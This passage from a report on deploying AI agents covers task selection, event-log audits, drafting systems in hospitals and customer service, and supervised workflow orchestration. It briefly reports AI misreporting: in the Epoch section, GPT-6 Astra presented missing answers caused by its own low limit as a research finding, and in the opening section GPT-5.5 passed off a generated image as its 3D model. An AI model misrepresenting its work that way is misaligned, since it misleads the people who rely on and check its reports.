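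Fixed workflows also have drawbacks, because they can't handle unforeseen cases and they become outdated. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it warned in its guidance that prompts and skills written for earlier models were "often too prescriptive", and advised customers to consider removing old instructions if the model did better without them (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A workflow built around the weaknesses of a 2025 model may therefore limit a 2026 model. It can even keep a company from upgrading, as it did for some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed.

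Some tasks can now be automated, at least in part. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that job.

### What a 41% success rate means

If an agent with a 41.3% success rate sent 100 such projects straight to clients, about 59 would fall short of the standard, and the clients would have to work out which ones. In 2025 many failures were easy to spot, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. Failures have since become harder to spot. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of its own crude 3D model. An evaluator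 had to open the 3D model to find this out.

Software can't yet replace those evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it on older models. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still help a company compare two agents.

The same 41% looks much better when a person reviews each project. Evaluators needed 11.4 minutes per project on average, while the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Reviewing 100 projects would take 19 hours, and the 41 acceptable ones could replace about 470 hours of work if they were of typical length. A real buyer would need longer to review each project, because the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare against. Even so, the index is good evidence for using agents on this kind of work as long as people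 keep reviewing the output.

The score doesn't transfer to other jobs. An agent that fails most animation projects may be nearly perfect at sorting emails, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. The upward trend is more informative, but better models account for only part of it. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until the work passed or the money ran out. Some of the agents' success therefore came from this automatic checkpoint.

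The result about project length is a good reason not to set an agent's freedom by how long a job takes a person. It doesn't refute the idea that errors accumulate over an agent's steps, because human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. For example, a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

Partial success can also look better than it is. On Epoch's tasks, the leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, but Hong and colleagues say that all of those outputs would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models,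 including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the employee standard. However, these are research tasks, and much office work is more routine.

The objection that workflows become outdated as models improve is the hardest to answer, but it applies mainly to limits on the order of steps. A hard-coded order of lookups may handicap a better model in a way that a $50 cap on refunds does not, though the company may decide to raise the cap. When models improve, it makes sense to let the agent choose more of its own steps first, and to leave its permissions and approvals unchanged until there is evidence about the errors it makes.

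### Choosing a task

Much of what decides whether a task suits an agent has to do with the task and not the model. Four questions cover most of it:

| Question | Favours more freedom | Favours less freedom |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the task come up? | Daily, so the company soon learns the error rate | A few times a year |
| What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it? | A small sum, or a record that staff can correct | Injury, a large payment or a lost customer |
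| How easy is it to check the result? | Code can test it, or a person can judge it in seconds | The reviewer has to redo the work |
| Is the necessary data available? | The agent can read all of it, and it is current | Some of it is out of date or in people's heads |

The best questions to start with are how serious an error would be and whether it could be undone, because those answers alone can decide how much freedom the agent gets. Adding all the answers into a total score would be a mistake, because a task that comes up 1,000 times a day still needs a person's approval if one error could injure somebody and no automatic check would stop it.

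For ordinary errors, simple arithmetic shows whether review is worth the money. Review pays for itself when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of one review

Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, each review costs $2 in staff time, and an error loses the whole refund. Review then prevents an average loss of 72 cents on a $40 refund, which is less than the review costs, and $36 on a $2,000 refund. The break-even point is a refund of about $111, which would be a reasonable first guess for an approval threshold.

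The calculation's weak point is the error rate, which nobody knows before the agent has run. It also relies on averages, so it works for many small errors but not for rare disasters.

### An audit from event logs

Most companies already have records that help answer these questions. Business software logs each event in a case, such as "invoice received" or "payment block removed". Pal and Bhattacharya's audit, published in March 2026, uses such a log to find the points where an agent might reasonably act alone, before anyone builds the agent.

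The audit first divides the process into states. In their example, which covers purchasing from order to payment, a state combines the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice must match a record of the delivered goods, the value band, and whether a person or software acted. For each state s, the audit counts how often it occurred, N(s), and how often each next activity a followed it, N(s,a). The estimated probability of a next activity is p(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s). The audit then calculates three things:

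- Support, or whether the log contains enough examples. The "blind mass" is the share of all recorded transitions that belong to a pair of state and next activity with fewer than τ examples, where the company chooses τ.
- Entropy, or how unpredictable the next activity is: H(s) = −Σ p(a|s) × log₂ p(a|s). If the same activity always follows, entropy is zero. Two equally likely activities give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.
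- Risk, which depends on the money involved. If V(s) is the average value recorded in a state, then w(s) = log(1 + V(s)) / M, where M is the largest value of log(1 + V) for any state. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The escalation rule sends a decision to a person if N(s) < τ, or H(s) > h, or w(s) > w₀. A state has to pass all three tests before the agent may act alone. The rule also determines the cost of oversight. If an automatic decision costs A and a human one costs B:

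cost per case = A × decisions per case + (B − A) × escalated decisions per case

The researchers add a penalty for each wrong decision the agent makes alone. Loosening the rule then raises the total penalty but reduces the other cost.

The audit covered a public log from a multinational company, with 251,734 purchasing cases and almost 1.6 million events. The process had 42 states when described by activity alone, and only 3.2% of transitions belonged to pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples. Adding the other details increased the number of states to 668 and the share to 12.5%. Even a huge log can therefore contain few examples of the specific decisions an agent would face.

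The need for human review also accumulates over a case. With limits of τ = 50, w₀ = 0.6 and h = 2 bits, 72% of decisions could go through without a person, but only 50% of cases could do so from start to finish. Tightening the entropy limit to 1.5 bits still let 53% of decisions through, but only 7% of whole cases. Much of this drop seems to come from a few busy states. In the newest fifth of the cases, the 33 states with entropy between those two limits made up 13% of decisions, but 69% of cases passed through at least one of them. A company that wants more automation should probably study these states first.

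To test the audit, the researchers built a simple simulated agent from the oldest 80% of cases and ran it on the rest. It chose the most common next activity unless the rule sent the decision to a person.

| Entropy limit | Agent's accuracy when acting alone | Cases with no agent error | Cases with no agent error and no person | Human decisions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
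| 2.0 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Moving from the first row to the second reduces human decisions by 0.76 per case and the share of error-free cases by six percentage points. If a human decision costs $2 more than an automatic one, the change saves $1.52 per case, so it is worth making only if a case with an error costs less than about $25.

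The audit's estimates were also fairly accurate for single steps, coming within 3.4 percentage points of the agent's actual accuracy on average. They were too low for whole cases, because correct steps tended to occur in the same cases. At 2 bits, multiplying the step accuracies together predicted that 40.4% of cases would be error-free, but 49.6% were.

These percentages are not a forecast of how a real agent would perform, because the simulation contained no language model, counted a step as correct only if it matched what had happened in the past, and assumed that people never make mistakes. Some of the next activities are not the company's decisions, such as the supplier issuing a debit memo, so an agent can fail to predict them and still do its job perfectly. The entropy limits are also loose, since 2 bits is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

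A low score also needs interpretation. If clerks have always approved a certain kind of invoice without reading it, the log will show near-zero entropy, and the audit will classify that habit as safe to automate. The audit is most useful for ruling tasks out and for finding the busy states that need closer review.

### Two purchasing tasks

The same log contains a task that passes and one that fails. The task that passes is turning a purchase requisition, an employee's request to buy something, into a purchase order. About 46,000 of the cases begin with a requisition, so errors would soon show up in the figures. In 99% of instances the order follows directly, which puts the entropy close to zero. Both documents are in the same system, and code can compare them field by field. Staff can usually correct a wrong order before the supplier ships anything. An agent could handle orders below a set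 value alone, with larger ones going to a buyer.

Creating orders from requisitions might not require an agent, though. If the requisitions arrive as structured forms, ordinary code can do it more cheaply. A language model is useful when employees write requests as free text or attach a supplier's quote as a PDF. The most predictable steps tend to pass the audit, but they are often the ones that least need a model.

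The second task is handling a price change on a very valuable order. For one common type of item, the log has only 658 examples, which is enough to pass the support test at τ = 50 but few for decisions about so much money. The next step is about as unpredictable as a choice among seven equally likely options (2.88 bits). An error could be expensive, and it is hard to reverse once the company has paid the invoice. To check the new price, a reviewer may need to know what the buyer and supplier agreed, which could be in an email or not recorded at all.

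This task does not meet the criteria for cost, checking or data, so the buyer should decide whether to accept the change. An agent can still collect the contract, earlier prices and correspondence, and point out inconsistencies between them.

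## Drafting and summarising for a person to approve

When a task is too risky for an agent to finish, as with the price change on a valuable order, the agent can still draft text for the person who decides. This is the simplest pattern to build because the software only has to produce text. Whether it is worth building depends mostly on how much faster checking a draft is than writing one, and on how many errors the check catches.

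### Building a drafting system

Hospital discharge summaries are a useful example because several hospitals have published how they draft them. The summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened during the stay, and one Stanford doctor estimates that each takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write. Stanford built a drafting system called MedAgentBrief and tested it for ten weeks in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a similar tool at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. A reply to a complaint or a summary of an insurance claim goes through the same stages.

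Someone first has to choose the source documents. MedAgentBrief used the notes that doctors write on admission and during the stay. A narrow selection leaves out facts, while a broad one includes old versions and contradictions, so the designers also need a rule for which source to use when two disagree. In a refund case, for example, the payment record should probably override the customer's memory of the payment.

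The next stage is to retrieve the relevant passages. If everything fits into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the simplest method is to supply it all in date order. The models at NYU Langone, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, couldn't take in a whole hospital stay, so the tool summarised each note, combined the notes into daily summaries, and wrote the draft largely from the differences between one day and the next. These summaries of summaries often got the order of events wrong. Newer models have longer windows and don't need this workaround, but a large archive still needs a search, and the draft will omit whatever the search misses. It makes sense to test the search separately by checking whether it finds the passages that staff relied on in old cases.

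The model then writes to a template. Stanford's doctors designed a template with one line on why the patient came in, a short overview and a section for each diagnosis. A template makes drafts quicker to check because the reviewer knows where to look. It should allow "not found in the record" as an answer, since a model that has to fill every field may make something up.

Each claim also needs evidence, preferably a link to the exact passage, because a link to a 40-page file saves the reviewer little time. NYU Langone added citations after its study so that doctors could check facts quickly.

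Automatic checks run before anyone sees the draft. Ordinary code can confirm that every required field has an entry, that all the sources belong to the same customer, and that each date and amount in the draft appears in the cited passage. It is harder to check whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it. A second model call can compare the two, but it may repeat the first model's mistake. According to TechTarget, MedAgentBrief revised its first draft by going through the notes in date order with cross-checks.

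How a draft appears on screen affects how people use it. Taobao's customer service workers could send a suggestion with one click, and they did so in 17% of chats. They edited a suggestion before sending it in about 4%. One click is reasonable for an offer to speed up an exchange, but a list of medicines should appear beside its sources and take more effort to approve.

The system should also avoid writing drafts that nobody needs. At a large New York health system, a tool drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and that better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%.

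Finally, the system should save both the draft and the approved version. Small and colleagues measured editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another:

share edited = character changes ÷ length of the longer text

How much a reviewer changes a draft may have little to do with how serious its errors were. Correcting a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one character, while rewriting a clumsy paragraph takes hundreds. In the NYU Langone study, AI-drafted summaries were edited less than doctor-written ones but ended up with slightly more false statements. Junior doctors had three minutes to improve each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI drafts and 44.8% of the doctors' summaries. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the AI-drafted ones more complete. But they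 judged the doctor-written version freer of invented or erroneous details in 26% of comparisons, and the AI-drafted version freer of them in 9.5%.

It is therefore worth asking reviewers to label the errors in a sample of drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used a short form for this at UC Davis Health in California, where an AI scribe listened to appointments and drafted the notes. Doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill it in. Edit records are still useful for spotting changes in how carefully people review. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and it is probably worth checking how closely the first doctor read the drafts.

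### Customer service at Alibaba

The best evidence on drafting at work comes from a trial of the Taobao assistant. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen customer service workers access to the assistant, while 3,045 others worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. Ni and colleagues compared the two groups before and during the trial, using about 2.56 million chats.

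Because 18% of the workers with access never used a suggestion, the researchers estimated both the effect of having access and the effect of using the suggestions:

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.18 higher |
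| Customers who came back with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

Access to the assistant saved about five seconds per chat, out of an average of almost eight minutes. Customers were a little happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new authority, so a worker who could not offer a refund before still couldn't. Better-drafted replies are therefore unlikely to resolve complaints that are mainly about a company's refund rules.

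The effects differed widely between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their ratings before the trial. In the bottom fifth, access raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.7%. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. The top workers seem to have spent more time in other chats after using a suggestion, which slowed their replies to the first customer. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the overall increase in time away was only marginally significant.

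The changes in ratings look too large. Top workers used suggestions in about 18% of their chats, so an overall fall of 0.28 means that using one lowered their rating for that chat by roughly 1.5 points out of 5, which is hard to believe when they were free to ignore the suggestions. Part of the pattern may be chance, since workers with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next, and those with unusually high ratings tend to do worse. A comparison with similar workers in the control group should remove this effect. But bottom-fifth workers with the assistant improved by 0.80 points in total, about the same as the gain attributed to the assistant, so almost none of their improvement was counted as natural rebound. The increase in repeat contacts is more convincing, because nobody sorted the workers by that measure.

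Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Generative AI at Work*, which followed 5,172 customer support workers as a company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, with a small decline in quality. The gains were largest for relatively rare problems, which workers had had little chance to learn about.

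The 15% and 1.1% figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured output per hour in technical support, where conversations are long and complex. Taobao's chats are short, follow standard procedures and overlap, so the length of a chat is a poor guide to how many a worker finishes in an hour. Together, the studies give good reason to offer drafts to new staff first, and to let the best workers turn them off until the company has checked those workers' repeat contacts.

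### A trial of AI-drafted clinical notes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two AI scribes, which record an appointment and draft a note for the doctor to edit. The trial included 238 doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA. For two months, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a second could use Nabla, and a third worked as usual.

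Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla. That is 41 seconds faster, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the net saving was 23 seconds per note. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was a bit over a minute for each.

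Doctors in both AI groups reported less burnout, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a later comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, in which using scribes was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. The clinicians were not randomly assigned, so those who adopted scribes may have differed in other ways.

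### When a draft saves time

Suppose writing a document takes W minutes and reviewing a draft takes R minutes. If the reviewer rejects a share q of the drafts and writes those documents from scratch, then:

average time = R + q × W

Drafting saves time as long as q is below 1 − R/W. If writing takes 20 minutes and review takes 5, the break-even point is a rejection rate of 75%:

| Drafts rejected | Average time | Time saved per document |
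|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 25% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 75% | 20 minutes | None |
| 90% | 23 minutes | 3 minutes lost |

So even a mediocre drafting system can save time if review is quick. If review takes 15 minutes, though, the break-even point falls to 25%. Any editing counts as review time, which is one reason good drafts can disappoint. In a small study of reports on patients with chronic diseases, three doctors rated AI drafts about as good as their own writing but reported no significant time saving. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) attributes this to their responsibility for the result, which meant they still had to verify everything. Review time can also vary enormously between people. Some social workers told researchers that they checked AI transcriptions and summaries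 in a few minutes, while others spent hours, according to Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*

The easiest way to make these figures look better is to review less carefully. Suppose 25% of drafts contain a serious error, a five-minute review catches all of them, and each rejected draft adds 20 minutes. The average time is 10 minutes (5 + 0.25 × 20). If reviewers instead skim each draft in one minute and catch only a fifth of the bad ones, they reject 5% of drafts and the average falls to 2 minutes (1 + 0.05 × 20). On a manager's dashboard, the system would look five times as fast, and its drafts would seem to have improved because the rejection rate fell from 25% to 5%.

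But for every 100 documents, 20 now go out with a serious error. Skimming saves 800 minutes, 400 on review and 400 on rewriting rejected drafts, so it is a false saving if each of those errors later costs more than 40 minutes of work. If each costs more than 90 minutes, the company would have done better to write everything by hand. (This assumes that handwritten documents are free of serious errors. They aren't, so a fair test should count the errors in those too.)

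Published time savings can leave out human review. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool cut the time to prepare written summaries for drug submissions by about 97%. For one submission, the tool took 3.7 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand. But the measurement ended at the first complete draft, before anyone had checked it against 18,870 pages of source documents.

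Asking people how much time they save isn't reliable either. Doctors in the Stanford pilot thought MedAgentBrief saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but the computer logs showed three minutes at most. The researchers' explanation is that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing from scratch. Less effort is a real benefit, and the doctors' burnout scores improved, but it doesn't justify a smaller team.

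### How drafts go wrong

Four kinds of failure are common, and each needs a different check:

| Failure | Typical sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Readers ask for facts that were in the record | List important items in the sources that the draft lacks |
| Invention | A claim has no source, or goes further than its source | Compare each claim with the cited passage |
| Wrong person or record | A detail doesn't fit the rest of the case | Match customer and case numbers, and check who said what |
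| Steered judgement | Reviewers agree with the draft even when it is wrong | Have people judge some cases before they see the draft |

Omissions were the most common error in both California hospital pilots. At UC Davis, doctors rated 356 notes and found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About 5% of the notes had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. In feedback on 100 Stanford summaries, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had invented information.

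The balance between fabrications and omissions depends on the system. A Japanese hospital's tool for rehabilitation summaries produced 19 fabrications and one omission, according to *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*. Newer models probably make fewer errors of every kind than these systems from 2024 and 2025, but a company needs to measure the error rates of its own system.

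An invention is easier to spot than an omission because the reviewer can see the invented sentence and check it. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, explains that to find an omission, the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. The reviewer must either know the case already or reread the sources, and rereading takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save. Citations don't help much, since every sentence in a draft can be perfectly cited while the most important fact is missing. Studies probably undercount omissions, because the people rating the drafts can miss them too.

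One Stanford summary correctly stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drugs to prevent an unrelated problem. A reader could easily have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. The doctor who reviewed the summary rated it likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

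Reviewers who don't know the case are the least able to catch an omission, but they also benefit most from a summary. April Liang, one of the Stanford doctors, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients whom she had met shortly before they went home. One draft alerted her to a patient's anaemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of. A draft can therefore prevent omissions as well as introduce them. For unfamiliar cases, a sensible safeguard is to have code list every medicine, abnormal test result and unanswered request in the record and mark those that the draft doesn't mention.

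When an AI summary invents something, it is often a plausible link between true facts. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of simulated patient records which said that a dose was raised because the patient's diabetes control had worsened. The dose was raised because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the test that would show whether control was worse. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports that summaries of phone calls between doctors have also recorded a drug as given when someone was only considering it. Words such as "because", "due to" and "was given" are worth checking first.

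A draft can confuse two people even when the system opens the right file. At UC Davis, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Matching case numbers would not have caught this, because both people came up in the same conversation. In customer service, a similar error could occur when someone writes about a parent's order or forwards another customer's email. The draft should identify whose order or medicine it describes so that the reviewer can check it.

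A draft can also steer the reviewer towards a conclusion. On Taobao, workers in the bottom fifth used a suggestion in 40.4% of chats when the AI's diagnosis matched the category they recorded at the end, and in 37.0% when it didn't. For the top fifth, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that workers used the suggestions selectively, but the gaps are small. The figures may also understate the problem, because a worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have recorded the wrong category too, making the chat count as a match.

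Customers' behaviour may make a wrong diagnosis harder to detect. When workers used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief confirmation. This saves everyone time if the diagnosis is right, but leaves the worker with less information that could contradict a wrong one. For problems where a wrong diagnosis would be expensive, the worker could ask an open question and choose a category before the suggestion appears.

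## Running a multi-step workflow under supervision

A draft has no effect until somebody sends it, but a supervised workflow may act on other systems before a case is finished. One case can last for days, so the design has to cope with crashes, missing documents and reviewers on holiday.

The insurance-approval system that Pan and colleagues label C01 is a good example, with fixed stages for coverage, medical necessity and risks. They mention that insurance agents of this kind assist nurses and that people usually make the final check, but they give few other details. The version below adds a nurse's sign-off and a submission stage. Its patients, rules, dates and amounts are illustrative.

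Suppose a hospital wants an insurer to approve an MRI scan of a patient's back. The insurer requires at least six weeks of pain, six weeks of physiotherapy, and a doctor's examination within the past 30 days.

### How the orchestrator moves a case

The orchestrator treats the process as a state machine, which is a list of the states a case can be in and the permitted moves between them. A case might be "reviewing necessity", "waiting for a document", "waiting for the nurse" or "submitting". It can move to "submitting" only after a nurse approves it, so a model can't submit a case by writing "this request is approved" in its output.

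| Stage | Data it receives | Data it passes on | Test before the case moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage lookup | Plan number, procedure code, planned date | Plan status, the insurer's criteria and their version | The plan is active on the planned date |
| Medical-necessity review | The criteria and the patient's records | For each criterion: met, not met, not found or conflicting, with the passage and its date | Every passage exists in the record |
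| Risk identification | The findings and the draft request | A list of problems, such as evidence that will soon be too old | Dates in the list match the record |
| Nurse's sign-off | The request, findings, problems and sources | A decision on one version of the request | The request and its sources haven't changed |
| Submission | The approved request | The insurer's receipt number | The receipt matches the case |

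Each model call returns structured output, a form with named fields and a fixed set of permitted values, so code can check it before the next stage starts. As with drafts, these checks can't determine whether a passage proves the point. In the real C01, a second model scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases. They also review a random sample of the rest because a model can be confident and wrong.

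After each stage, the orchestrator saves the output, the current state and the number of attempts. If the server crashes during risk identification, the case resumes there with the earlier findings intact. The AWS guide *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends ending a stage where the completed work is useful on its own. In this workflow, findings meet that test only when the set is complete.

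When a step fails, the orchestrator should identify the kind of failure before trying again, as AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* advises. If the insurer's server is busy, it makes sense to retry a few times, waiting longer each time. If the plan number doesn't exist, retrying is pointless. If the model returns a badly filled form, the orchestrator can send it back once with the error message and, if that fails, pass the case to a person. Each stage also needs a time-out, since a step that hangs never reports a failure.

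Waiting for approval is another state in the workflow. The orchestrator saves the case, sends the nurse a request with its own ID, and pauses. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a code sample from a company that makes orchestration software, the workflow can wait for days without using any computing power, and it accepts a decision only if the ID matches the pending request. The sample's timer survives a crash, but it is set to five minutes, which is far too short for a busy nurse. If the timer runs out, the workflow ends with a time-out result and doesn't take the action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

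### Three cases

The cases below differ mainly in what the necessity review finds.

| Criterion | Normal case | Missing document | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of pain | Met | Met | Met |
| Six weeks of physiotherapy | Met: clinic reports eight weeks | Not found: referral only | Conflicting: clinic reports eight weeks, doctor's note mentions two visits |
| Examination within 30 days | Met: 26 days ago | Met: 12 days ago | Met: 9 days ago |
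| Next state | Identifying risks | Waiting for a document | Waiting for the nurse |

In the normal case, the review happens on a Monday. The risk stage records that the examination will be too old after Friday, so the orchestrator sets the approval to expire then. The nurse checks the three passages and approves the request on Tuesday.

In the second case, the record contains a referral to physiotherapy but no report from the clinic. The right answer is "not found", because the patient may well have attended, and "not met" could end a valid request. The orchestrator requests the report from the clinic, sends a reminder after three working days, and hands the case to the nurse after five. Calling the model again wouldn't produce the document, and each extra call adds a risk that the model will mistake the referral for proof of attendance. When the report arrives, the case resumes at the necessity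 review. The orchestrator also rechecks the plan and the age of the examination, since both may have changed during the wait.

In the third case, the model passes on both passages and the nurse calls the clinic. She learns that the doctor meant a course of physiotherapy from the previous year, and records this with its source. The case then goes back to the necessity review, so the remaining tests still run. A rule that clinic reports override doctors' notes would have given the right answer here, but the wrong one if the clinic had sent another patient's report.

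### Repeating a step without repeating its effects

Suppose the orchestrator submits the approved request and the connection times out before a receipt arrives. The insurer may have the request, may never have received it, or may still be processing it. Resending it could create a duplicate, but giving up could leave the patient without a scan.

This problem comes up often, because retries and restarts both run a step again. Steps therefore need to be idempotent, meaning that running one several times has the same effect as running it once. Reading a record is idempotent, but charging a card normally isn't. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two settings for AWS's own orchestration software. The default, "at least once", reruns an interrupted step, while "at most once", with retries switched off, does not. The guide says at one point that the second setting makes a step run "exactly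 once", but "at most once" includes zero times, as Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains.

If the insurer's system supports idempotency keys, the orchestrator can safely resend the request. It attaches the same key to every attempt, and the insurer processes only the first request with that key. A duplicate-request error on the second attempt usually means the first attempt worked, so the orchestrator should treat the error as a success and fetch the receipt.

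AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends calculating the key from the workflow's ID, the type of task and the content of the request. But if a restart runs the language model again and it words the request slightly differently, the key changes and the insurer receives two requests. Mistral AI's *Activities*, a guide to the company's workflow software, allows outputs to differ between attempts as long as the effects are the same. The simplest way to achieve this is to save the final text before submission and build the key from the case number and the approved version.

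Keys can expire, and some systems don't support them. In those cases, the orchestrator can query the insurer's system to check whether the request arrived. However, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an empty result doesn't prove the request failed, because it may still take effect later. The orchestrator should wait until the first request can no longer take effect, then check, and resend only if the check finds nothing. If nobody knows how long to wait, a person should contact the insurer.

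Zhu and colleagues also tested different ways to choose the next recovery action. In 37 simulated cases, a planner that searched several moves ahead and three simpler methods each confirmed a safe completion in 28. They then had two language models handle the recovery in 58 paired trials. The models confirmed completion in 30 trials when given the evidence and the planner's recommendation, but in only 9 when given the evidence alone. The simulation supplied a full list of possible outcomes, which no real company has. Even so, the results are a good reason to put recovery rules in ordinary code rather than leave recovery to the model.

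### Undoing a completed step

Sometimes a later step fails permanently and the earlier steps have to be undone. In the standard method, described in Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, the orchestrator saves instructions for reversing each step as it finishes, then follows them if retries and alternatives fail. This doesn't restore the original situation exactly. For example, cancelling a flight may return only part of the fare. The reversal can also fail, so it needs its own retries and an alert to staff.

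*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method for agents that choose their own steps. The software logs every tool call and pairs it with an action that undoes it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". After a failure, it retries, then gets an alternative from a model, and finally undoes the completed steps, starting with the ones that depend on others. On complex test problems, recovery led by a language model used 1.5 to 8 or more times as much time and model output as RAC.

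The software treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find an action that undoes it. A company should instead assume that such a tool does have side effects, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Automatic rollback can also be the wrong choice. In Microsoft's example, a traveller has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. The traveller would probably rather change hotels than lose the flights, so Microsoft leaves the decision to the traveller.

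*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. In the MRI case, the hospital could withdraw a mistaken request, but the insurer might keep it on file and compare it with the corrected one, so it is better to find the mistake before submission.

### Arranging the model calls

The necessity review could be one model call or twenty. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists five arrangements, which leave different decisions to the model:

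| Arrangement | What the model decides | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each call builds on the last | The content of each step | The task has clear steps, and one call gets them wrong too often |
| Router: a call sorts the case, and code picks the branch | The category | Different kinds of case need different treatment |
| Parallel calls: several run at once | The content of each part, or one vote | The parts are independent and speed matters, or extra opinions help |
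| Orchestrator with workers: one call divides up the task for others | The subtasks and their content | Nobody can predict the subtasks |
| Generator with evaluator: one call writes and another criticises | The content, and whether it needs another round | Clear criteria exist and revision measurably improves the result |

In the fourth arrangement, the "orchestrator" is itself a model. The ordinary software that stores the case still has to run around it.

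A chain suits the overall MRI process because the necessity review depends on the criteria from the coverage lookup. A router could come first if scans, drugs and operations need different checks. Assessing the three criteria in parallel calls could cut a one-minute review to 20 seconds, but that would make little difference if the request then waits four hours for a nurse.

A workflow can also make the same call several times in parallel and take the majority answer. If each of three calls is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But calls to the same model with the same records tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. An evaluator that uses the same model as the generator also tends to share its mistakes. Each round of evaluation takes two calls, one to generate and one to evaluate, so three full rounds take six.

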